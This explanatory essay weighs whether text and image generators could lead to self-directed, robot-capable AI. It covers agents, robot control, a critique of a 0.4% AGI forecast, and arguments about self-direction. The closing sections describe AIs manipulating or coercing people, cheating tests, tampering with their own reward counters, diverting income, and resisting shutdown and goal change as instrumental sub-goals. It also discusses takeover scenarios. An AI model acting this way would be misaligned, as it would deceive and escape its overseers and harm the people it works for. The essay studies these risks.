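# From text and image generators to self-directed, physically capable AI: whether the path is plausible and what it would require

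## The proposed path and the terms needed to follow it

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or video resembling the material their developers trained them on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do image generators such as Midjourney. On its own, a generative model does nothing until someone gives it an input, and it produces only words or pixels. Developers have given these models tools, left them to work on tasks for hours at a time and connected some of them to robots. Some researchers think this line of development could lead to machines that pursue aims of their own in the physical world, and perhaps to a population of machines that no longer needs people. Others think such a population is many decades away or will never exist.

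Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose models, meaning large models trained mainly on text, images and computer tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" more broadly, to include specialised robot models. The narrower sense, which excludes models specially trained for robots, is more useful here because one open question is how well a general-purpose model can operate a robot it never trained on.

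### From generator to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit.

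A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, "participants" goes from less than three times as likely as "students" to about seven times as likely.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The training software hides the next token of a real text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave it, and adjusts the parameters to make −log *p* smaller. This quantity is about 2.5 when *p* is 8% and about 0.2 when *p* is 80%. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a function from sequences of tokens to probabilities, which is how *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model. The definition includes no goal and no memory beyond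 the sequence.

Image generators start from noise. In the method that recent models increasingly use, flow matching, the training software takes a real picture *x*₀ and a field of random noise *ε* and mixes them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t ε*

Here *t* runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The model receives the mixture and learns to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction in which the picture changes as the noise grows. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) sets out this scheme, and *HiAR* (2026) applies a version of it to long videos. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, uses the model to predict the direction, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats until *t* reaches 0. A text prompt, fed in at each step, steers the result.

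Many video generators process all the frames of a clip at once in this way. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains that this is slow and doesn't allow changes partway through, and describes an alternative that predicts one frame after another. The alternative matters for robots because it can take in new information between frames.

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action or tool, receives the result and continues. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a language model becomes an agent only inside software called a harness, which supplies what the model lacks. At minimum, this includes memory that carries over between calls and tools that act on something outside the model. Liu gives the usual short definition, agent = model + harness.

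Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a web shop's orders are failing. The harness puts the request into the model's context, the text the model takes as input, along with a list of the available tools. The model, still only predicting tokens, writes a short structured command to read the server's log. The harness recognises the command, runs it and appends the log to the context. The model then continues, perhaps writing a command to edit a file and another to place a test order, until its output marks the job as finished or the harness reaches a limit.

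The model only writes text, and ordinary software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. An agent's abilities therefore depend on how good the model's choices are and on what the harness connects the model to. The same model can buy things if it is connected to a payment tool, or move a robot if it is connected to the robot's control interface.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets a stricter test for a harness, which must have four parts: the loop, a tool interface, a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and controls that work whether or not the model follows instructions. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Requiring controls suits engineers who want a dependable product, but it is a poor way to identify which systems can act. By de Macedo's own account, a system without controls still acts, but nobody can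 contain it or tell whether it did what it reported.

After next-token training alone, a model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Developers then train it further, first on examples of instructions paired with good responses, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer. In the second case, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the token sequences that led to successful ones more likely. Next-token training favours text that resembles what a person would have written, whereas rewarding outcomes favours whatever completes the task, even if no person has done it that way. Developers can apply such rewards to whole runs of an agent, including its tool calls.

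The goal in such a run usually comes from a user, in ordinary language. An AI is self-directed to the extent that it chooses what to do without step-by-step human instruction. An agent that picks its own steps towards a user's goal is self-directed only to a small degree.

### What a robot adds

A robot has sensors and actuators. The sensors include cameras and the gauges that report the robot's joint angles; roboticists call this sense of its own state proprioception. The actuators are mostly motors. Each independent way in which a robot can move is a degree of freedom, and many robots have one for each motorised joint. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) counts 44 on the Fourier GR-1, a human-sized robot with six motors in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist, three in the head and six in each hand. The Robotera Star-1 has 55, because each of its hands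 has twelve.

The policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), its inputs are camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's proprioceptive state, and its output is an "action chunk", a short run of future movements. A large model may produce only a few outputs a second, but the robot often receives tens or hundreds of commands a second, a rate called the control frequency. Chunks let the robot carry out one series of movements while the model computes the next.

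Beneath the policy runs a faster loop. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that in nearly all current work the policy outputs a target position, 5 to 50 times a second, and leaves the force to a servo controller that runs up to 1,000 times a second. *Tune to Learn* (2026) gives the rule for one seven-jointed arm:

torque = *K*ₚ (*q*_target − *q*) − *K*_d *q̇* + a feedforward term

The joint's actual position is *q* and its speed is *q̇*. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the policy's target position, and the second damps the motion. This arm's policy outputs 50 targets a second and its controller runs 1,000 times a second, so the controller recalculates the force twenty times for each target.

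As a result, the policy does not directly control how hard the robot pushes, and a target that works with one robot's stiffness and damping can fail with another's. A movement learned on one body therefore transfers less easily than a command to read a file, which works in much the same way on any computer.

Most robot training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while software records what the robot senses and does. Teleoperation can also be used to do the work itself, so footage of a robot folding shirts may show a person's skill rather than a policy's. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-and-language model that developers train further on robot data until it outputs movements. A world action model builds on video prediction and predicts both what the robot will see next and the movements that bring it about. A general-purpose model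 can instead write code that calls the robot's existing controls. An attempt is zero-shot if the model had no training on that task, object or place.

### Seven links, each with two conditions

The path from a generator to machines that keep themselves going has seven links. Each link depends on what the AI must be able to do (the capability condition) and what it must have available, such as computing power, money, accounts, people or connected machines (the access condition).

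| Link | Capability condition | Access condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding scenes and instructions | Works out from images and words what is present and what someone wants | Camera feeds, screens or documents that show the current situation |
| 2. Acting through tools | Issues commands that work, reads the results and adjusts | A harness with tools, and permission to use them |
| 3. Finishing long tasks unaided | Keeps to a goal over many steps and recovers from its own mistakes | Computing time and stored memory for the whole task, with no step that waits for a person |
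| 4. Directing itself | Chooses what to do, and at the higher grades what to aim for | A process that keeps running between requests, with room to act on its choices |
| 5. Obtaining access | Gains money, accounts, computing power or people's help by earning, persuading or breaking in | A starting foothold, such as an internet connection, and sellers, employers or systems that let it in |
| 6. Physical skill | Moves a body well enough to handle unfamiliar objects and places | Robots with adequate hands, sensors and batteries, connected to the AI |
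| 7. Upkeep and production of its own hardware | Repairs, mines, manufactures, generates power and solves the new problems these bring | Control of mines, chip factories, power plants and robot factories, with enough robots to run them |

An AI can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a hypothetical AI that has every skill needed to keep itself running but still depends on people, because humans have kept the building and maintenance of power plants to themselves. If those people vanished, the AI might struggle to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. Conversely, an agent may have the password to a machine that it cannot operate competently.

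The links also require different kinds of measurement. Researchers express the capability in link 3 as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length here means the time skilled people take to do the task. A long time horizon is not evidence of self-direction, because an agent could spend a week sorting out a company's accounts without choosing the purpose of the work.

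### Three end points

A model that moves a robot on request needs understanding and physical skill. If it controls the robot by calling its functions as tools, it also needs tool use, and if a chore lasts all afternoon, it needs the ability to carry out long tasks. It doesn't need its own aims or a way to obtain anything, because its owner supplies the request and the robot.

To pursue its own aims in the physical world, an AI needs the first four links, with self-direction at one of the higher grades. It must also obtain access, unless its operators have already given it enough. For physical tasks, it needs either robots it can control well or people who will do the work. It does not need to be able to make chips. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

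The most demanding end point is a self-sufficient AI population. Planned Obsolescence defines this as a set of AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to constantly repair power lines, buildings and machines. To make copies, they might at first need only more efficient software, so that more AIs fit on the same chips. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to replace exhausted resources and cope with pollution from their own industry.

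This end point requires understanding, tool use, long tasks, physical skill and upkeep, all at a very high level. It also requires self-direction, since nobody would be left to give instructions. But the AIs' aims need not conflict with anyone's, and they need not have seized anything. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, which would give the AIs control of the machinery through ordinary business. A self-sufficient population could therefore consist of obedient systems, and a system that disobeys could cause harm even if it were far from self-sufficient.

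An industry can be heavily automated and still depend on people. A later essay in Planned Obsolescence gives farming as an example. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but by 100% without people, because the machines would stand idle. The essay uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone can barely produce something in a given sector, "parity" for the point at which losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" for the point at which output would rise if the humans left. Adequacy in AI production comes close to self-sufficiency, though an industry that can barely keep running for a while is not yet able to grow indefinitely. Machines may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company has a reason to hand over all the work while people still do it far better.

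### Links out of order

The table is ordered for ease of explanation, and the capabilities need not develop in that order. Factory robots had narrow physical skills long before any machine could follow a spoken request. An agent can also act in the physical world by hiring people before any robot is good enough, which matters more to the question of AI acting on its own aims. Given a bank account and a messaging tool, it could pay a courier to collect a parcel, then an electrician to install the equipment inside. It would need to understand the situation, use its tools, see the job through and have money to spend, but the courier and the electrician would provide the physical skill.

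*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, takes the idea much further. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is far more sceptical than Cotra about self-sufficient AI, accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them, well before robots could replace them. He doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take far more because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered across the world. If a necessary material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there. An AI population that relied on such workers would not count as self-sufficient, but Cotra points out that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure for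 them.

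## Estimates that multiply the probabilities of each step

One way to estimate the chance of completing a chain of steps is to give each step a probability and multiply them. The fullest attempt concerns a related goal, transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance of reaching it within twenty years at 0.4%. The paper was written for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which defined transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

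That definition is very demanding. It excludes a superhuman AGI that costs more than the workers it replaces, as well as a cheap one that fails at many jobs. It also requires robots, because valuable tasks include plumbing and nursing.

### The ten steps

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
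| 2. They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. The cost of running an AGI drops below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
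| 8. Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₁₀) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁ and … and A₉)

The rule holds for any events in any order, but each factor after the first has to be the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, the 46% for chips and power assumes that fast-learning, affordable AGI and good robots already exist. Sanders has said that his figure for chips without those conditions would be much lower.

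Sanders explained many of the paper's numbers in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the algorithms would probably arrive by 2043, but gave this only a 60% chance because easier problems were taking longer than twenty years and AI scientists had often been overconfident. The second step concerns skills that a machine can learn only by acting and seeing what happens. A self-driving car can practise in simulation, but simulations are imperfect, so companies also pay people to supervise fleets that drive millions of miles. The later the algorithms arrive, the less time remains for this training before 2043.

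The third step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, and that an early AGI might need between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁵. Over much of that range, the computing power would cost far more than $25 an hour.

The last five steps cover only disasters bad enough to delay transformative AGI past 2043. The paper puts the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. The 95% in the table implies that about half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. The paper's main concern about war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of TSMC, which the paper says makes all advanced AI chips.

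### How sensitive the total is

The ten factors have a geometric mean of 58%, so ten steps at 58% each would give the same 0.4%. Ten steps at 80% would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. To reach 50%, the average step would need a probability of about 93%. Small differences in judgement about each step can therefore greatly change the final estimate.

Setting the probability of avoiding each of the five derailments to 100% raises the total only to 1.1%. The low estimate comes mainly from the five technical steps, and correlation matters most among those steps.

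Suppose all five technical steps depend on how fast AI research moves. There is an even chance that it moves quickly, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success, or slowly, in which case each has 20%. Taken separately, each step has a 55% chance, and five factors of 55% multiply to 5%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

½ × (0.9⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 30%

The chain rule gives the same 30% if the forecaster applies it properly. Each success is evidence that research is moving quickly, so the probability rises from 55% for the first step to 77% for the second, 87% for the third, 89% for the fourth and 90% for the fifth. A forecaster who used 55% for all five steps would get about 5%, which is too low by a factor of six, even though 55% is the right figure for each step considered separately.

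A second route to the goal also changes the total. If the routes succeed or fail independently, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Adding an independent route with a 10% chance to the paper's 0.4% gives a combined chance of 10.4%. The likelier route accounts for nearly all of that total, so a forecaster who carefully estimates one route but overlooks an easier one learns little about the chance of reaching the goal. It is just as easy to overestimate that chance by imagining many routes. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a combined chance of 64%.

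### The multiple-stage fallacy

Commenters on the forum soon objected that the paper's estimate was an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky says people make this mistake because they don't adjust later probabilities enough for the success of earlier stages, avoid probabilities near 100%, and forget that some stages are optional.

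Yudkowsky's example of the first habit, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver carried forward his existing view of Trump when he considered the later stages. Silver should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the world after watching Trump win everything up to March.

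Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the same contest to illustrate the second habit. In late March, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance, which implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone who had read that people's 90% predictions often fail might have lowered the second number as overconfident and ended up with a worse forecast.

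Multiplying the probabilities of each step can still be a valid method. Online shops routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of visitors who view a product, the share of those who put it in the basket and the share of those who pay. But shops have data on each stage, and nobody has data on how often the invention of AGI is followed by cheap robots.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer knew of the danger and had tried to avoid it by using conditional probabilities. He also argued that his critics were the overconfident ones, because their position required nearly every step to be close to certain. His own factors ranged from 16% to 95%, which he considered quite uncertain, and this uncertainty made the product small.

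The reply works if a forecaster's doubts about the steps are separate. But if they mostly come from uncertainty about how fast AI research will go, greater uncertainty should raise the product, as in the example of the fast and slow worlds. Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and the need for factories were "massively correlated". He maintained that the conditional figures already allowed for this, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they allowed for enough correlation.

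One commenter pointed out that the paper's odds of a derailment over Taiwan probably didn't take the earlier steps into account. If chip production has already grown massively by step 5, it has probably spread beyond Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage than it would have in 2023. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the odds might be too high.

### Requirements that can stand in for one another

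Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in the same discussion. He argued that the list is needlessly conjunctive because it treats things that can make up for each other as separate requirements. He compared it to finding the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average. That chance is one half, but requiring each quantity to be above its own average would give 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

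Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cheaper chips make wasteful algorithms affordable. How good the robots must be also depends on how good the AI is. Christiano thought that a powerful enough AI could manage with existing robot bodies, and that an AI of intermediate ability might manage with humanoids costing millions of dollars each. He later clarified that by "powerful" he meant beyond human level, and that an AI of human ability would need cheap bodies much like ours.

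Sanders answered the comparison by pointing again to conditional probabilities. Conditioning gives the right probability of clearing all five bars, but the question that matters is whether the combination is good enough. The paper allows for some trade-offs. It considers the possibility of AGIs much more efficient than the brain, which Christiano first overlooked and later acknowledged, and it averages the need for new chip factories over a wide range of computing requirements. But it still treats robots and learning speed as separate requirements.

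Sanders made a good argument of his own about robots. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and use very little energy. If existing robot bodies were good enough for most jobs, companies could already pay people in poor countries a dollar an hour to operate them remotely, which would supply human-level intelligence. Such jobs were rare in 2023, which suggests that the bodies were part of what limited robots. The test is imperfect, because remote operators have to cope with delays and usually can't feel what the robot touches.

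Christiano and Sanders also disagreed about learning. Christiano pointed out that people learn to operate unfamiliar machines within tens of hours, and that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel. Another commenter added that medical students must train for years because nobody can copy a senior doctor's brain, whereas a trained AI can be copied at once. Sanders doubted that parallel copies would help much where feedback is slow, costly or dangerous, and gave the example of teaching children to swim.

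Self-driving cars provided evidence for both sides. If driving takes 1% of a brain, the paper's method implies that it needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations a second, yet Christiano estimated that the computers in existing cars performed about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but noted that the cars still struggled with crowded car parks, or with a firefighter waving them past a fire, and that handling such cases might take far more computation. He was willing to lower his estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of ten to a hundred, which he said would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the third step. The total probability would then be between 0.6% and 0.9%. Christiano admitted that in 2017 he had expected the public to be able to hail driverless taxis in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, when the actual number was zero or one.

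A commenter also pointed out that the list includes events that could derail progress toward AGI but none that could put it back on track. Examples could include an international race to build AGI, an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI, or an AGI that is too expensive for ordinary work but good enough at science to make the missing breakthroughs. If each of these three has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 14%, and the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to a little over 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the estimate rises to about 3%.

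The commenter himself noted that 5% may be too high, because if the world is likely to miss the target by decades, a push has to accomplish much more than a disaster does. Sanders nevertheless accepted that the paper had not given these scenarios explicit probabilities, and that including them would be "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers. The 0.4% is therefore best read as the probability of one route.

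Both men thought their biggest disagreement was about AI speeding up its own development. Christiano expected automated research to shorten the path drastically, which would raise all five technical factors together. Sanders argued that if AI did half the work of a laboratory with 400 employees, those employees could do the work of 800. He thought this would be welcome but not revolutionary, because bottlenecks would remain and researchers would still have to wait for computing power and experiments.

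### What has happened to the cost of running AI

Prices since 2023 allow a partial check on the third step. According to the paper, hardware and software together had to improve on the cost-efficiency of computing at the time, or on the efficiency of the brain, by a factor of at least 100,000. Over twenty years, that requires improving by a factor of about 1.8 each year.

Hardware alone would fall well short of a 100,000-fold improvement in twenty years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate that compounds to about 190-fold in that time and would take 44 years to reach 100,000-fold. Better software would have to supply the remaining factor of about 500.

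The total improvement has so far been much faster than the hardware trend. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

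If the price falls 13-fold a year, a 100,000-fold fall takes four and a half years. But Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Even at the slower rate, a 100,000-fold fall would take seven and a half years.

Estimates of the trend vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the expected cost of one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a standard set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition. The historical record is also short. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates the measured 13-fold trend from 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the figures for earlier years are extrapolations that also draw on outside research.

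A larger difficulty is that doing a job differs from answering exam questions. One reader of the Epoch AI article observed that finished work also involves retries, checking and human sign-off, and expected the price of all that to fall much more slowly. Another suspected that investors were subsidising the prices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers some evidence on longer work. It examined how the length of task that AIs can complete grows when the AI may cost no more than a set fraction of what a human would. Even under the tightest limit, the length doubled about every three months. However, the AIs may have succeeded mostly on tasks that happened to be cheap for their length.

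All these measurements track the price of something AI can already do. No system yet does nearly all valuable work, so that capability has no price to track. If such a system appeared in 2036 and cost $1 million an hour, its price would have to fall 40,000-fold to reach $25. That would take about four years at 13-fold a year, comfortably meeting the 2043 deadline, or about seven years at 4.7-fold, only just meeting it. Neither rate would be fast enough for a system that first appeared in 2041 at the same price. The record since 2023 makes the 16% estimate look much too low for a capability that arrives early, but it is much weaker evidence about one that arrives late.

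Setting the third step to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product to only 2.5%. Cheaper operation would also make other steps more likely, because an AI worker that needs less computation needs fewer chips and less power, and developers could afford more training runs. Raising steps 2, 3 and 5 to 90% gives a product of about 10%.

Chip supply has grown quickly too, though demand still exceeds it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. At 2.6-fold a year, computing capacity would increase tenfold in about two and a half years.

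The first step is still uncertain. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Cheaper models do not make motors, robot hands or batteries cheaper, so the robot step needs separate evidence.

About three and a half years of the twenty have passed, and none of the five derailments has stopped AI development. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five would now be about 45%, up from 38%.

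In 2023, Sanders also named self-driving cars as evidence about the skills that machines must learn in the real world. He would become much more optimistic about AGI if, by 2030, the cars could quickly learn to drive in places with unfamiliar signs and rules. His view would not change if driverless taxis operated across the United States but were rare elsewhere. He would become more pessimistic if the taxis still struggled with crowded car parks.

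### Steps the other end points do not need

The 0.4% estimate is for AI that can do nearly all work as cheaply as people by 2043. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the world's economic output. In their table, the probabilities for the first step and the five derailments alone multiply to 23%, and including faster-than-human learning lowers this to 9%. These figures are only a rough guide to how much higher those probabilities would be, because the two estimated the derailments for the whole path.

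A model that moves a robot on request doesn't need most of the steps on the list. The robot can be expensive, the model doesn't have to match the cost of human labour or learn every trade, and nobody has to build new chip factories.

A company has a reason to replace a $25-an-hour worker with a machine only if the machine costs less, but an AI pursuing its own aims could act at a hundred times that price if it had its own money or an operator who kept paying its bills. It could also skip the robot step by hiring people. The table has no step for self-direction or for obtaining access, so multiplying its ten factors doesn't estimate how likely such an AI is.

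A self-sufficient AI population would need its robots, power stations and factories to produce at least enough to replace themselves before they wore out. The robots would not have to be cheaper than human workers once there were no humans to hire. The step for chips and electricity would still apply, though perhaps only on the scale of a small population. The population would also have to handle every essential task. Handling nearly all of them would not be enough if, for example, it could not repair the machines that etch its chips. Such a population could arrive long after 2043.

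## Arguments about whether AI agents come to direct themselves

Nobody has the data to calculate how likely AI agents are to become self-directed, so the case for and against rests on arguments, several of them older than today's agents. These arguments are often about different things, and distinguishing three grades of self-direction helps to separate them.

| Grade | What the AI decides | Example |
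|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing means | How to reach a goal that someone has set | Told to find out why a web shop's orders fail, an agent decides to read the server log |
| 2. Managing sub-goals | What to work towards next, over weeks or months, for the sake of a goal that someone has set | Told to keep the shop profitable for a year, an agent decides to reduce returns and works on that all spring |
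| 3. Pursuing its own final goals | What to aim for in the end | An agent diverts the shop's income to a purpose that nobody gave it |

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a sub-goal only because it helps achieve something else. A robot that moves on request needs, at most, to choose how to carry out the request. A self-sufficient AI population would have to manage sub-goals for decades, but people could have set its final goal before they vanished.

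Only an AI that pursues its own aims needs final goals of its own, and even then a person can give it a goal that has much the same effect. For example, an owner might tell an agent to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date. This could harm people about as much as if the goal were the agent's own.

An AI could also acquire a final goal by accident. In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines developers who train an AI to be harmless, but it learns an unintended version of harmlessness that includes minimising harm in the distant future.

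### Why people turn tools into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very powerful AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. A tool and an agent can calculate the best action in the same way, but the agent then carries it out instead of showing it to a person.

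Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not be content with tools:

1. People want results more than advice. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are only a substitute.
2. If a person must approve or carry out every action, that person becomes the slowest part of the process as the AI improves.
3. Acting also helps an AI learn, because it can choose what to try and see what happens.
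4. Agents therefore outperform tools, and competition pushes people to use them.

The claim about the slowest part is an application of Amdahl's law. If the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time and the AI becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the human's share of the original time. In Branwen's example, a human overseer who causes half the delay in a share-trading system prevents it from running more than twice as fast. If someone spends one minute checking nine minutes of AI work, and the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, the process speeds up only about ninefold. The check then takes 92% of the time, so the owner has far more to gain from dropping it than before.

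Chess shows how the value of a human partner can disappear. In contests that allowed players to use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors such as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen uses a robot arm to show how acting can help a system learn. A collection of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that only studied them would learn little. A system that controls the arm can try a movement, improve on it and try again. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

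The argument depends most on the assumption that the benefits of agents' speed and skill outweigh the harm from mistakes a human checker would catch. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument would be weaker if companies that were free to use agents kept to advisory tools for valuable work without falling behind rivals. So far, developers have moved towards agents, as Branwen expected.

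But this pressure favours only the first two grades. Customers who would rather not drive still want the car to go where they choose. A very broad instruction, such as "earn money", leaves the agent more to decide but does not give it a final goal of its own. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way for a tool to gain more control. When asked for the best plan that uses its owner's resources, a planning tool may find that the AI itself is the most effective resource. It may then recommend that the owner let it act, though the owner would still have to agree.

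### What training by reward selects for

A different argument concerns training, and it doesn't require anyone to want a more independent AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. The reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Developers reward AIs for completing hard tasks.
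2. On hard tasks, attempts that persist and find ways around obstacles succeed more often.
3. Training strengthens whatever led to success, whether or not anyone asked for it.
4. AIs therefore acquire a general tendency to pursue goals, and those goals may differ from the intended ones.

Suppose that half of a model's attempts stop at the first obstacle and succeed 10% of the time, while the other half look for a way around it and succeed 40% of the time. Persistent attempts then make up 80% of the successes. If the next round of attempts has that same mix, they will make up 94% of its successes. Real training adjusts parameters rather than copying attempts, but it also tends to make persistent attempts more common.

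The arithmetic doesn't determine what the model learns to persist at. It may learn to finish whatever task the user sets, which is what developers want, or to pursue something that happened to accompany the reward. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrates the difference in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with a chess robot that stores its number of wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make the stored number as large as possible, it can skip the chess and simply increase the number, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win actual games.

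The argument that AI agents will come to direct themselves depends on their moving from pursuing a goal during a task to having a goal that outlasts it. Some agents cheat in tests, which suggests that training can favour the measured result over the intended one, but the cheating may end with the test. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, stresses that a system trained with rewards need not seek them. The argument would be much weaker if a comparison between models showed that heavy training on hard tasks made them no more likely to continue after a user cancelled the work, or to pursue things nobody had requested.

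### Instrumental convergence

Some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls the resulting behaviours "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five such sub-goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

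Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI has a final goal that depends on the future.
2. For most such goals, staying switched on, keeping the goal and controlling more resources make success more likely.
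3. The AI can recognise this and act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals or circumstances outweighs the benefit.
5. The AI therefore tries to stay on, protect its goal and gain resources.

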